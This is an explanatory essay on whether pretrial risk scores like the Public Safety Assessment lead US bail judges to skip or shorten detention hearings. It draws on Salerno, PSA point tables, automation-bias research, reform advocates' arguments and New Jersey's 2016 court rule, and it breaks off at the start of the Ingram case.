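# Do Risk Scores Lead Judges to Skip Evidentiary Hearings in Bail Decisions?

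## What a bail judge must decide and how a risk score reaches the courtroom

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the accused person goes home or waits in jail for trial. This bail decision comes before anyone has proved the charge. Many courts now give the judge a risk score, a number or category that estimates, from records of past defendants, how likely a released defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. In many places, the law lets a judge keep someone in jail as too dangerous or too likely to flee only if the prosecution proves it at a hearing. Critics of the scores worry that a busy judge will rely on the score instead of requiring that proof. How serious this worry is depends largely on what the hearing is meant to establish and what goes into the score.

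### From booking to the detention hearing

In an invented but ordinary case, police arrest a 21-year-old man for stealing a car. He has another charge pending and one misdemeanor conviction, and he missed a court date last year. Officers at the jail book him, which means they take his fingerprints, record the charge and look up his history.

While the defendant is in jail, an official calculates his risk score. In San Francisco, according to the Superior Court, the probation department uses the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used bail risk tool, to make a release recommendation to judges after the arrest and before the first court date. The score is based mostly on records. According to Salt Lake County's *Public Safety Assessment* page, sources include state and national criminal-history databases, and defendants may have to provide some of their own history.

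The next step is the first appearance, the short hearing at which a judge decides on release, conditions or bail. New York City courts call this hearing an arraignment and hold most arraignments within 24 hours of arrest. Picard, Rodriguez and Rempel (2022) describe the routine there in *Moving Past Arbitrary Bail*. The prosecutor speaks first, summarises the allegations and any criminal record, and argues for bail or some other condition. The defence lawyer responds, and then the judge rules. The whole exchange often takes only minutes.

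The judge can release the man on his own recognizance, which is a promise to come back, or release him under supervision or with an electronic monitor. Where the law still allows money bail, the judge can set an amount. The police can keep holding him only if a neutral magistrate finds probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to think that he stole the car. That finding doesn't establish whether he will return to court or hurt anyone.

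If the prosecutor wants to jail the defendant until trial with no prospect of release, many laws require a detention hearing, where the prosecution must prove that no conditions of release would be enough. Lawyers call a hearing evidentiary when both sides present evidence and can contest it. The defendant has a lawyer and may testify and call witnesses, and the judge must give reasons for detaining him.

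Where money bail is allowed, judges have long been able to keep a defendant in jail without proof that he is dangerous by setting bail higher than he can pay. Gouldin (2016), in *Disentangling Flight Risk from Dangerousness*, calls this pretextual preventive detention and cites studies from as early as 1927 that found judges doing it. So in many courts, the practice that risk scores replaced often lacked careful proof, and comparisons of hearings before and after the scores arrived need to account for that.

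### Flight risk and dangerousness

For most of American history, bail law dealt only with whether a defendant would return to court, not whether he would hurt someone. Predictions of danger moved into bail hearings during the 1970s and 1980s, and in many courts came to dominate them, according to Koepke and Robinson's *Danger Ahead*. New York has stayed closer to the older rule. As Picard and colleagues explain, its courts must release people without conditions unless there is a risk of flight, and New York City's risk tool estimates only the chance of returning to court.

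The questions of flight and danger call for different evidence. Old warrants, a second passport or the lack of a fixed address bear on flight, while threats, weapons and injuries bear on danger. The remedies also differ. A text-message reminder may get a forgetful defendant to court but will not restrain a violent one. The standard of proof can differ as well. Before a judge may find that no conditions would keep the community safe, the federal Bail Reform Act of 1984 requires clear and convincing evidence, a standard between "more likely than not" and "beyond reasonable doubt". The Act sets no such standard for flight, and federal appeals courts have generally required only "more likely than not".

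Gouldin argues that judges tend to blur the risks of flight and danger, which may lead them to overestimate both. Having to name the risk gives a judge some political cover for releasing a person who poses only one of them, and it lets an appeal court see what the decision rested on. When Gouldin wrote, most risk tools made the problem worse by merging flight and danger into a single score for "pretrial failure", with the PSA as the exception.

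The PSA's separate score for court attendance does not quite measure flight. *How the PSA Works*, a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the organisation that promotes the tool, defines failure to appear as missing a pretrial hearing when the court responds with a warrant or something similar. This includes both a defendant who leaves the country and one who misses court because his bus broke down. The guide also counts an arrest by citation or summons as a new arrest, which is far from what most people mean by danger.

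### What the Supreme Court upheld in Salerno

The leading American case on detaining defendants before trial because they are considered dangerous is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Salerno* (1987). Federal prosecutors had charged Anthony Salerno and Vincent Cafaro in a 29-count indictment and asked the trial court to hold both men under the 1984 Act. They described Salerno as the boss of the Genovese crime family and Cafaro as one of its captains.

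That detention hearing was less like a trial than the word "evidentiary" suggests. The government relied on a detailed proffer, which is a lawyer's summary of evidence, or a set of documents, offered in place of live witnesses. Much of it described wiretapped conversations. The government also offered testimony from two of its trial witnesses, who would tie Salerno to two murder conspiracies. Salerno attacked their credibility and offered character witnesses and a doctor's letter. Cafaro presented no evidence and dismissed the recordings as "tough talk". The judge ordered both men detained.

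By six votes to three the Supreme Court upheld the Act. Detention for danger was regulation and not punishment, the majority held, and the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive bail did not confine the government to worrying about flight. The majority leaned heavily on the limits that Congress had built in. The Act reached only people facing serious charges. It gave them a prompt hearing, capped the length of detention through the speedy-trial rules and kept them apart from convicts where practicable. At the hearing itself, the majority relied on these safeguards:

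- the defendant has a right to a lawyer, may testify, may present information "by proffer or otherwise", and may cross-examine witnesses who appear
- the judge works from factors listed in the statute, including the charge, the weight of the evidence, the defendant's history and the danger that release would pose
- the government must prove its case by clear and convincing evidence
- a judge who orders detention must write down findings of fact and reasons, and the defendant can appeal at once

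The majority wrote that "in our society liberty is the norm" and that detention before trial is "the carefully limited exception". Justice Marshall, dissenting, thought the exception intolerable whatever its limits, because people whom the law presumes innocent are jailed for crimes that nobody has yet committed.

Salerno does not guarantee a full hearing with witnesses, though people often cite it as if it did. The defendants brought a facial challenge, attacking the Act as a whole and not its use against them, so the procedures only had to be adequate for detaining at least some people. The right to cross-examine covers witnesses who appear, and a prosecutor who works by proffer may bring none. The majority was not suspicious of prediction itself, and repeated an earlier remark that there is "nothing inherently unattainable about a prediction of future criminal conduct". But it insisted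 on an adversary hearing at which the government proves "an identified and articulable threat to an individual or the community". A separate dispute is whether a score built from other people's records can ever prove such a threat.

### How the PSA turns a record into scores

Most risk tools in criminal courts simply add up a few numbers. *Man and Machine*, a research review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), found few real uses of machine learning in this field. The PSA's weights seem to come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, with the results rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easy.

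The tool uses nine factors to produce a score for failure to appear (FTA), a score for new criminal arrest (NCA), and a yes-or-no flag for new violent criminal arrest (NVCA). The points below come from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). The table has eleven rows because two of the factors also have a variant.

| Factor | FTA points | NCA points | NVCA points |
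|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current offence is violent and defendant is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent conviction | – | 1 (one or two), 2 (three or more) | 1 (one or two), 2 (three or more) |
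| Missed court date in past two years | 2 (one), 4 (two or more) | 1 (one), 2 (two or more) | – |
| Missed court date more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |

The FTA total, which runs from 0 to 7 points, and the NCA total, which runs from 0 to 13, are each converted to a score from 1 to 6, with 6 the highest risk. Four or more NVCA points trigger the violence flag.

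For failure to appear, the car thief gets 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the court date he missed last year. Those 4 points convert to a score of 4. For new arrest, he gets 2 points for his age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the misdemeanor and 1 for the missed date. Those 7 points convert to a score of 5. For new violent arrest, he gets 2 points, which is too few for a flag.

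Small changes in the facts have uneven effects. If he were 23, his NCA points would drop from 7 to 5 and his NCA score from 5 to 4. If he had taken the car by robbery, a violent offence, his FTA and NCA scores would not change, but his NVCA points would rise from 2 to 4, which would trigger the NVCA flag.

A score of 5 is also a position on a scale, not a five-in-six probability, and it has no fixed relation to any legal standard of proof.

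The table leaves out how strong the evidence is, whether he has a job or a family, where he lives, and whether anyone is afraid of him. Judges typically get that information from other sources, including the arresting officer's report, the lawyers' arguments and sometimes the victim, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research. Because none of it counts toward the score, the lawyers can change the score in court only by showing that the record is wrong.

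The tool's rules at least make that kind of correction possible. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires courts to print the result for each of the nine factors on every report, calculate the scores with software, and never combine the three scores. Local versions vary. Kentucky's shows judges levels such as low, moderate and high instead of numbers, according to a Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019).

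### From scores to a recommendation

To turn a 4, a 5 and no flag into a recommendation, a court needs a decision matrix, a local table or list of steps that assigns a recommendation based on the scores and charges. The PSA's promoters call it a Release Conditions Matrix, and New Jersey calls its own the Decision Making Framework (DMF). Local officials have to write their matrix before they start using the tool. Software such as the *PSA Scoring App* then applies the matrix automatically and prepares the report.

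Suppose that in the car thief's county the cell for FTA 4 and NCA 5 reads "release with weekly reporting". The matrix moves anyone with a violence flag up one level, and for a short list of charges, including robbery, it skips the cells and gives "no release recommended". The judge is advised to release the car thief with weekly reporting. If a robber has the same age and record, his FTA and NCA scores are the same, but the judge is advised to keep him in jail.

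So a recommendation can rest on the charge as much as on any statistic. *Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices* (Lowder et al., 2023) examines how much weight such tables give to each. Koepke and Robinson object that the choices inside a matrix are moral ones, about how much risk justifies how much loss of liberty, and that they usually escape public debate. Both points seem right. A regression cannot determine whether a score of 5 should lead to weekly reporting or detention. The matrix also complicates the evidence, because a judge who "follows the score" may be following a view of robbery that local officials wrote into the table some years earlier.

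### Automation bias

The psychological part of the critics' worry is called automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice even when other available information shows that it is wrong or incomplete. It can lead a person to act on wrong advice, which is called a commission error, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it, which is called an omission error.

A bail judge would make a commission error by treating the car thief as unlikely to return to court even though his lawyer has papers showing that he missed last year's court date because he was in hospital. An omission error could occur if he had been threatening a former girlfriend, which no PSA factor covers. The sheet might recommend release, and the judge might never reach the page of the police report that describes the threats.

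The idea comes from research on cockpits. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues put pilots of highly automated aircraft through simulated flights in which they could make both errors. They described the bias as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ...". Skitka then ran a cleaner test on 80 undergraduates, which she details in *Automation*, a report for NASA. The students flew eight simulated flights, tracking a target while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right.

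On six occasions the aid failed to alert students to an event. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, against 0.18 for students who had only the gauges. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted. Students followed it an average of 3.92 times, and only one student never did, even though students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84, so an aid can improve the average while causing errors that people would not have made alone.

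It isn't clear how far this applies to bail judges, who have nothing like the student pilot's gauge that was always right. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) points out that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where a person could in principle check the answer. In forecasting tasks, which include predicting who will miss court, researchers have more often reported the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people see a system make mistakes and stop relying on it. Complex tasks and time pressure seem to increase over-reliance, while having to answer to others for one's decisions seems to reduce it. Bail judges work under time pressure and many face voters, so theory alone can't predict whether they will rely on risk scores too much or too little.

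### Where courts use scores in 2025 and 2026

Use of the PSA is still spreading. In July 2026, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Implementing the PSA* listed four states that use it statewide (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) and 148 counties and cities in 24 other states. Nineteen of those counties and cities are listed as starting in 2025 or 2026, thirteen of them in New Mexico. The tool's promoter keeps the list and asks new users to get in touch, so it may still include places that have stopped using the PSA. It also excludes all rival tools. *Where Are PRAI Being Used*, from the campaigning project Mapping Pretrial Injustice, covered common national tools more broadly and around 2020 counted 11 whole states and 178 additional counties using them.

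Pretrial risk tools can differ from county to county. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, part of the US Justice Department, surveyed 43 states and found that the choice of tool was most often local (54 percent), with a statewide standard in 27 percent. In North Carolina, eleven counties named their tool in a 2023 survey for the UNC Criminal Justice Innovation Lab's *Pretrial Risk Assessments in North Carolina*. Six used the PSA, four used a tool from Virginia and one had built its own.

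Some places have cut back on risk scores, most of them only partly, and Texas is the clearest example. According to the Texas Office of Court Administration's *Public Safety Report System (PSRS) Information for District and County Court Judges*, magistrates must consider a state report on the defendant before setting bail for all but the most minor charges. The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, bars that report from including a risk score or a bail recommendation. But the ban covers only the state's report, and four Texas counties, including Dallas and Harris, are still on the PSA list.

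California lets courts use risk scores but requires validation studies and published data. These requirements can demand little of a small county. Sutter County's *Pretrial Risk Assessment compliance with SB 36 & AB 3364* page refers readers to data from two similar counties instead of its own. Spokane County, Washington, dropped a custom-built tool in January 2019, but the local newspaper, The Spokesman-Review, reported that the county was replacing it with the PSA.

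### What "skipping the hearing" could mean

People who say that judges skip the hearing because of a score can mean three quite different things.

The court may hold no detention hearing. The judge reads "no release recommended" at first appearance and sets bail higher than the defendant can afford, and no hearing follows. A low score can also prevent a hearing, if the prosecutor sees it and never asks for detention, but that defendant is at home and has little reason to object. Counting hearings alone would not distinguish the two cases.

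The court may also hold a hearing with little real evidence. The prosecutor hands up the score sheet and a police affidavit, the lawyers argue for a few minutes, and nobody testifies. This would appear in court statistics as a detention hearing, and only a transcript or an observer could show how little it involved. Holding such a hearing and skipping the hearing altogether are both procedural shortcuts, in which the score replaces part of the process and the court calls, hears or tests less evidence than it otherwise would.

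The third possibility is that the court holds a full hearing, with witnesses and cross-examination by the defence, but the judge follows the sheet's recommendation and would have done so whatever the witnesses said. A transcript can't establish this, because a judge who weighed all the evidence and happened to agree with the score would leave the same record. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher has to find out what the same judge would have decided without the score.

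## The argument that scores replace hearings, and the replies

Human Rights Watch (2017) argued that scores crowd out hearings in a letter to two groups campaigning against money bail. It agreed with seven of the groups' eight published principles for reform but objected to the fourth, which accepted risk scores as long as courts limited the harm. Supporters of that compromise usually say that the score will be only one part of the decision, and that a detention hearing will supply the facts about the individual. John Raphling, who signed the letter, thought that this "places too much hope in our judiciary".

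The argument is that judges want to get through their cases, and following a score's recommendation is quicker than listening to a lawyer present evidence about one defendant. A judge with a crowded calendar will therefore tend to follow the recommendation, even where the rules entitle the defendant to a hearing.

Human Rights Watch had some evidence for this argument, though it did not compare hearings before and after courts began using a score. Its April 2017 report on California, *Not in It for Justice*, described how judges use bail schedules, which are county lists of bail amounts for each crime. The listed amount should apply only until the defendant reaches court, where the judge should decide on bail for that person, but many judges just applied the list. The chief public defender of Contra Costa County called the habit expedient, adding that "it requires no independent thought,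 and it provides easy cover for judges". A Santa Barbara judge said much the same and blamed the few minutes available for each case. The report predicted that judges would treat recommendations to detain in the same way, and that bail hearings would become "less substantive and more hurried".

The comparison with bail schedules is fair but incomplete, because a schedule gives the judge a reason to set bail, while a score sheet often recommends release. A judge who uses schedules as a quick way to keep people in jail may not be as willing to rely on a score that recommends letting them go.

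### What the argument assumes

Few people dispute that bail judges are short of time. *Redesigning NYC's Pretrial Release Assessment* (2021), by the behavioural-science non-profit ideas42, describes New York judges who must weigh dozens of factors and satisfy several parties in very little time. Picard and colleagues add that judges with little information and little time tend to fall back on mental shortcuts, though less of that research concerns bail. But the argument holds only if the shortage of time is why judges rely on the score. If judges with light and heavy calendars cut hearings short equally often when they see the same scores, lack of time is not the explanation.

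Another part of the argument is that judges have an interest in quick guilty pleas. In a June 2018 Q&A, Human Rights Watch reported that in six California counties, 70 to 90 percent of defendants accused of misdemeanors and less serious felonies pleaded guilty to get out of jail before their first possible trial date. Defendants who are already free fight their cases for longer, so if a tool often recommended release and judges followed it, court calendars would back up. Human Rights Watch expected judges to respond by overriding the tool or pressing administrators to adjust it. Santa Cruz County changed its decision matrix, and the number of people under pretrial supervision almost doubled. This shows how easily officials can adjust a matrix, but not that anyone did it to get pleas.

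Magistrates who handle only first appearances would make a good test of whether judges override release recommendations because they want guilty pleas. These magistrates gain little from a plea in a case they will never see again. If they override the recommendations as often as judges who also have to try the cases, the interest in pleas is probably not the cause.

Judges who want short hearings will behave differently from judges who want quick pleas. At first appearance, releasing a defendant on the score sheet's advice takes no longer than jailing him on it, so a judge who only wanted to save time that morning would follow the sheet either way, while a judge who wanted pleas would follow it only when it recommended jail. Raphling's letter mentions both habits in one sentence, as alternatives. Human Rights Watch's own research on overrides in California fits the habit of following the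 sheet only towards jail better.

The score also looks objective. The letter warns that "validated" and "evidence-based" tools make a prediction built from racially skewed records look scientific. If so, judges give the score more weight than the facts behind it. A researcher could test this by giving some judges the PSA scores and others only the nine facts used to calculate them. If both groups held the same hearings and made the same decisions, the scores' scientific appearance would not matter.

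The last assumption is that a score protects judges from blame. In *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, a 2018 article for members of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, Brandon Buskey and Andrea Woods of the American Civil Liberties Union explain why judges might want that protection. Judges face a public backlash when someone they release commits a crime, but they rarely face consequences for wrongly jailing someone, because a person in jail cannot show that he would have behaved if released. If protection from blame matters, judges who face voters should rely on scores more than judges with secure posts. Low scores should also make judges more willing to release people, since a judge can point to the score if a release goes wrong. If low scores don't have this effect, either judges do not see the score as protection or the protection is too weak.

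### The 2018 civil rights statement

On July 30, 2018, more than 100 organisations, including the ACLU and the NAACP, published a joint statement on risk scores. They wanted courts to end secured money bail and release most accused people without using scores. Most of the statement, reproduced on the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments* page, sets out rules for courts that use scores anyway. Several of those rules would stop a score from replacing a hearing.

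Under the statement's rules, a tool may recommend release but never detention. If it does not recommend immediate release, it must recommend a hearing, which starts from a presumption of release on recognizance. The prosecution must produce at least clear and convincing evidence of intentional flight or of a specific, credible danger to an identified person. Prosecutors who want a defendant jailed must ask for detention openly, not seek bail the defendant cannot pay. The signers also said judges need not see a score that fails to support release, because it only needs to trigger the hearing.

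Hiding the unfavourable scores is the cleverest of these rules, since a judge can't defer to a number she hasn't seen. But if everyone with a low score is released before court, she can infer that everyone who appears before her scored higher.

The two sides agree more about detention than their dispute suggests. In *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, Robinson and Koepke (2019) quote Arnold Ventures, the foundation that developed the PSA, as saying that courts should not use risk assessment "as the basis to detain someone". Robinson and Koepke, who had helped to develop the civil rights statement, conclude that a score can properly suggest a hearing at most, and they object to matrices that print "release not recommended". Some defence lawyers had also supported the tools, with four national defenders' organisations, including NACDL, issuing a joint statement in May 2017.

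Human Rights Watch wanted a similar hearing, with a lawyer, rules of evidence and proof of a specific danger. It also wanted police to cite and release most people accused of minor offences, so that few would need a hearing. It repeated the proposal in its *Submission to Illinois Supreme Court Commission on Pretrial Practices* (2019). A year later, Human Rights Watch (2020) urged Californians to vote down a law that would have made every court use scores to decide who was eligible for release. Much of its complaint was about the law's weak hearings, which it said would have let judges order detention in nearly every felony case.

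### When a hearing is worth the judge's time

A small model with invented numbers shows where a score would remove hearings first. Suppose a judge holds a full hearing only if

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the hearing changes the decision, *L* is what a wrong decision costs the judge, and *c* is the cost of the time. All costs are in minutes of court time. A full hearing costs 45 minutes, the judge would give up 300 minutes to avoid one wrong decision, and a full hearing always reaches the right answer. Of 100 defendants, 60 have low scores, 30 middling and 10 high.

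| Score | Defendants | Share a full hearing would detain | Decision without a hearing | Chance that a hearing changes it | Value of a hearing | Worth 45 minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 5% | Release | 5% | 15 minutes | No |
| Middling | 30 | 30% | Release | 30% | 90 minutes | Yes |
| High | 10 | 90% | Detain | 10% | 30 minutes | No |

Judges skip hearings for defendants with the lowest and highest scores. As a result, they release three low-scoring defendants whom they would have detained after a hearing, and jail one high-scoring defendant whom they would have released.

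If the judge had no score and couldn't tell the three groups apart, all 100 defendants would get a full hearing. The judge would detain 21 of them after full hearings, so the decision without a hearing would be to release, and a hearing would have a 21 percent chance of changing it. Each hearing would therefore be worth 63 minutes, which is more than 45. Introducing the score in this court cuts full hearings from 100 to 30.

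But suppose the court is busier, and a full hearing must be worth at least 75 minutes of its time to be held. Without a score, the court holds none, because each is worth only 63 minutes. With the score, it holds 30, because hearings for the 30 middling defendants are worth 90 minutes each.

This matches the economic theory of information, in which evidence is worth gathering only if it might change what someone does. Economists call two sources of information substitutes when having one makes the other less worth getting, and complements when it makes the other more worth getting. A very high or very low score is a substitute for the hearing and lowers its value from 63 minutes to 15 or 30, while a middling score is a complement and raises it to 90. Advice therefore doesn't always make people investigate less, and whether the total falls depends largely on how much they were investigating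 before. The theory also suggests that a more accurate score could make the critics' problem worse, because if a score sorted everyone perfectly, no hearing would change a decision.

Blame makes a bigger difference than time. Say a hearing still takes 45 minutes and a wrongful release still counts as 300 minutes of the judge's time, but a wrongful detention counts as only 50. For a middling defendant, releasing without a hearing now carries an expected loss of 90 minutes (30 percent of 300), and jailing without one carries an expected loss of 35 (70 percent of 50). The judge jails him without a hearing, because a hearing would take 45 minutes and save only 35. No defendant gets a hearing. The judge releases the 60 low scorers and jails the other 40, including 22 whom a hearing would have released. Without the score, the same judge would jail all 100, also without hearings, so the score frees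 60 people and doesn't replace any hearings.

So far the judge has been free to detain people without a hearing, which the law upheld by the Supreme Court in *Salerno* does not allow. If the only alternative to a hearing is release, a hearing for a high scorer has a 90 percent chance of changing the outcome. If the judge treats a wrongful release as equivalent to losing 300 minutes, the hearing is worth 270 minutes, so the judge holds it. Robinson and Koepke say that part of the purpose of demanding hearings is to make detention take more effort for the officials who want it. A strict rule would stop the judge from skipping hearings for high scorers, unless the judge avoids the rule by setting unaffordable bail or holding a hearing in name only.

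Real scores are also much less decisive than the 90 percent in the table. According to Robinson and Koepke, people in the PSA's highest risk group have a 74 percent chance of success on release. That puts a defendant with the top score closer to the table's middling row, where a hearing is well worth holding. A judge who skips it may be reading "high risk" as close to certain, and Robinson and Koepke cite a study in which people vastly overestimated how often defendants with that label reoffend. For the highest scores, then, the critics' argument may depend more on the label and on blame than on the time a hearing takes.

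### Scores that free time for hard cases

Some defenders of scores have in mind roughly the busier court that the model describes. *Pretrial Risk Assessments*, a practical guide for judges by Robinson, Sassaman and Stevenson (2018), suggests using scores as a first screen to release a large group of defendants automatically, as Kentucky does. Judges then have time for in-depth hearings to find the few defendants who might pose an identifiable risk. The guide also warns that scores reflect a world biased by race and class, and Robinson later wrote the 2019 account of the civil rights case against scores with Koepke.

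Buskey and Woods, writing for NACDL, describe a fuller version of the same idea, in which people with low scores go home without a hearing and people with moderate scores get a hearing about conditions of release. A high score only allows the prosecution to ask for detention. To win, the prosecution has to bring specific facts beyond the charge and anything the tool has already counted. Otherwise, a prosecutor could use the same missed court date twice, once in the score and once as evidence. The R Street Institute's *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes* also notes that courts can use scores instead of a bail schedule to guide release before a defendant sees a judge.

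One reply is that scores free time for longer hearings. Suppose a court spends 10 minutes on each of 100 defendants. If it releases the 60 low scorers automatically, it saves 600 minutes, enough to give the ten high scorers an extra hour each and hear a witness or two in each case. But the court could also finish early or use the time for trials and pleas, and judges who want speed for its own sake would not choose longer hearings. The reply therefore needs a rule that makes the court spend the saved time on hearings.

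The court also may not need a score to save the time. Robinson and Koepke note that automatic release for whole categories of charge, such as misdemeanors, would also cut the caseload and leave time for careful hearings. Human Rights Watch told the Illinois commission that Philadelphia had increased releases without a risk tool and found no significant rise in new arrests or missed court dates. So both sides want to keep easy cases out of the courtroom but disagree about how to identify them. A rule based on charges is simpler and gives judges no number to defer to later, but a score can identify people for release whom the rule would miss, such as someone with a serious charge and a clean record.

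### Slobogin's case for following the score

Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, thinks judges ought to follow the score. In *Presumptive Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2023), he proposes that courts normally detain someone only when a well-validated tool rates the person as high risk. By "well-validated" he means that developers trained the tool on local data, re-evaluate it periodically, and have shown that its estimates match actual rates and separate riskier people from safer ones. A judge could depart from the result only on "extremely persuasive evidence". His examples are a defendant who has threatened to kill his wife if released, and one who now has a job and a car but had neither when he missed court before.

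Slobogin's main reason is accuracy. He cites a review by the psychologist Sarah Desmarais and colleagues, which found that structured risk assessments are more reliable and more accurate than unstructured ones. He also expects the rule to free a great many people. In data from Cook County, Illinois, the PSA rated only 7 percent of arrestees as high risk for missing court and 8 percent as high risk for violent crime. In San Francisco, the tool recommended detaining 17 percent of Black arrestees, while judges detained 65 percent. The corresponding figures were 24 and 58 percent for white arrestees, and 9 and 52 percent for Hispanic arrestees.

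Slobogin and Human Rights Watch make much the same complaint, that judges override recommendations to release defendants. Human Rights Watch concludes that courts should drop the scores and require real hearings, while Slobogin argues that the law should bind judges to the scores, because judges who are free to ignore them will drift back towards jailing defendants.

Slobogin also responds to people who want hearings about the individual, arguing that personal evidence can backfire because a judge may hear a story of hardship as a sign of danger. Judges may also understand the lives of middle-class defendants better than those of poor ones. They almost never write down their reasons for a bail decision, so a defendant can't easily challenge those reasons, while anyone can read the PSA's nine factors. Under this proposal, some cases would still have a hearing, but it would be about whether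 the defendant is an exception to the score.

Evidence that scores are more accurate than judges' unstructured predictions does not show that they would be more accurate than a judge who had spent an hour hearing witnesses. Human Rights Watch cares about the second comparison.

Even the PSA's highest-risk group also falls well short of Slobogin's own standard for detention. Slobogin argues that prolonged detention should require a risk close to probable cause, the standard for an arrest, which lawyers often put at 40 to 50 percent certainty. In the PSA's top group, 74 percent succeed on release. A New Mexico study that Slobogin cites put false positives at 71 percent if courts detained only people who scored 6. If courts applied Slobogin's standard, PSA scores could justify releasing almost everyone. That outcome would be closer to what the civil rights groups asked for than to any matrix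 that includes "no release recommended".

### Hearings that were already short

Another reply is that bail hearings were already too brief for scores to have replaced much. *Pretrial Detention and Bail* (2022) describes them as "often cursory", with little time spent on a defendant's risks, needs or ability to pay. Human Rights Watch's own report on California supports this, finding that hearings were extremely fast, that judges assessed the seriousness of an offence from the police report, and that no live witness described what had happened. If prosecutors called no witnesses before courts adopted scores, the scores can't be the reason they call none now.

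This reply is strong against the claim that judges used to weigh the evidence carefully and then stopped, but Human Rights Watch did not claim that. It predicted that poor hearings would get worse, and a five-minute hearing can still shrink to two minutes. States have also changed their laws while introducing scores, and some of the new laws require a proper hearing before detention. A court in one of those states can hold hearings as good as its old ones and still fall short of the new law.

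Picard and colleagues see the poor state of hearings as a reason to rebuild them, making them slower and better informed. Their ideas include a second appearance before the judge rules, lighter caseloads and written decisions. They concede that most reforms have not included such measures, so nobody knows how these measures would affect bail decisions.

### What each side expects a study to find

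These positions lead to different predictions, and some say much more about decisions than about hearings.

| Position | What happens to hearings | What happens to decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Judges follow scores to save time | For defendants with similar records, hearings get shorter and include less evidence, most of all in busy courts | Judges follow the sheet whether it recommends release or detention |
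| Judges want quick pleas | Hearings shrink mainly when the sheet recommends detention | Judges follow advice to detain and override advice to release |
| Scores free time for hard cases | Fewer low scorers have hearings, and everyone else has longer ones | More low scorers go home |
| Judges should presumptively follow scores (Slobogin) | Hearings matter less, and deal mainly with exceptions | Detention falls if the score binds judges, and creeps back up if it does not |
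| Hearings were already perfunctory | Little changes, because there was little to cut | Decisions may change in either direction |

Average hearing length would be a poor way to choose between them. If a court automatically releases the defendants with the easiest cases, the shortest hearings disappear, which can raise the average even if none of the remaining hearings get longer. A better study would compare defendants with similar records and charges before and after the court adopted the score, and would count the minutes, the witnesses and the questions the defence asked them.

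## How New Jersey let a recommendation count as proof

New Jersey has an unusually full record of how a recommendation came to carry weight at a hearing. Its voters amended the state constitution to replace a system based on money bail, and the Criminal Justice Reform Act took effect on January 1, 2017. A judge can now jail a defendant until trial only after a detention hearing at which the prosecution proves its case for detention by clear and convincing evidence. The law presumes release for almost every charge, and detention only for murder and crimes that can carry a life sentence.

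The court must hold the hearing at the first appearance or within three working days of the prosecutor's motion, unless either side gets a short delay. The defendant waits in jail until the hearing. The defendant has the same rights that the U.S. Supreme Court relied on in *Salerno*, and the rules of evidence do not apply.

### A committee worried about long hearings

Before anyone had held such a hearing, the New Jersey Supreme Court asked a committee of judges and lawyers to draft rules for it. The committee's *Report of the Supreme Court Committee on Criminal Practice* (2016) sets out four proposals and the vote on each.

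The most popular proposal, which passed by 18 votes to 8, asked the legislature to presume detention for more crimes, including manslaughter, sexual assault, first-degree robbery and carjacking. Members mainly wanted to save time, because they feared that hearings without a presumption would be long even in cases that would probably end in detention anyway. The new law also set deadlines for trying jailed defendants, and the committee thought scarce court time should go to trials.

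Some members wanted to add the same crimes by court rule, without waiting for the legislature. They warned that long hearings would otherwise overwhelm the courts, especially in urban counties. Opponents answered that the legislature had considered a longer list and left it out of the final law. This proposal failed 14 to 11.

Rule 3:4A(b)(5), which passed by 16 votes to 10, was a way around that objection. It let a judge treat a "no release" recommendation as prima facie evidence sufficient to overcome the presumption of release, without adding any presumptions. Prima facie evidence is enough to establish a point unless the other side answers it. Under the rule, the recommendation also "may constitute sufficient evidence upon which the court may order pretrial detention". Judges could still consider anything else the two sides presented.

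The committee said the rule was meant to address the same concerns as the longer list of presumptions, without the legal difficulty of creating presumptions by court rule. It also said that judges would benefit from an "objective, research-based risk assessment process". These reasons do not fit together well. Research on past defendants might justify giving weight to a recommendation based on the scores. But the crimes on the committee's list were, with one exception, the ones for which the state's decision matrix, the DMF, would recommend against release whatever the scores were.

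The committee also voted on a similar rule that left out the sentences about recommendations, but it failed by 14 votes to 13. The Public Defender and the ACLU objected to the version that passed, according to Chief Justice Stuart Rabner (2018) in *State v. Jonathan Mercedes*, the ruling that later removed those sentences. The Supreme Court adopted that version in August 2016.

The committee's report is strong evidence that people who ran the courts wanted the recommendation to replace part of the hearing to save time. Human Rights Watch had expected individual judges to take this shortcut under pressure from their calendars, but in New Jersey a committee wrote it into the rules before any hearings had been scheduled.

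### Ingram and the hearing on paper

Police in Camden arrested Amed Ingram at 1:08 a.m. on January 1, 2017, about an hour after the new law took effect. An officer reported seeing him with a loaded handgun. He scored 6 out of 6 for both failure to appear and new criminal arrest, and the recommendation was "no release".

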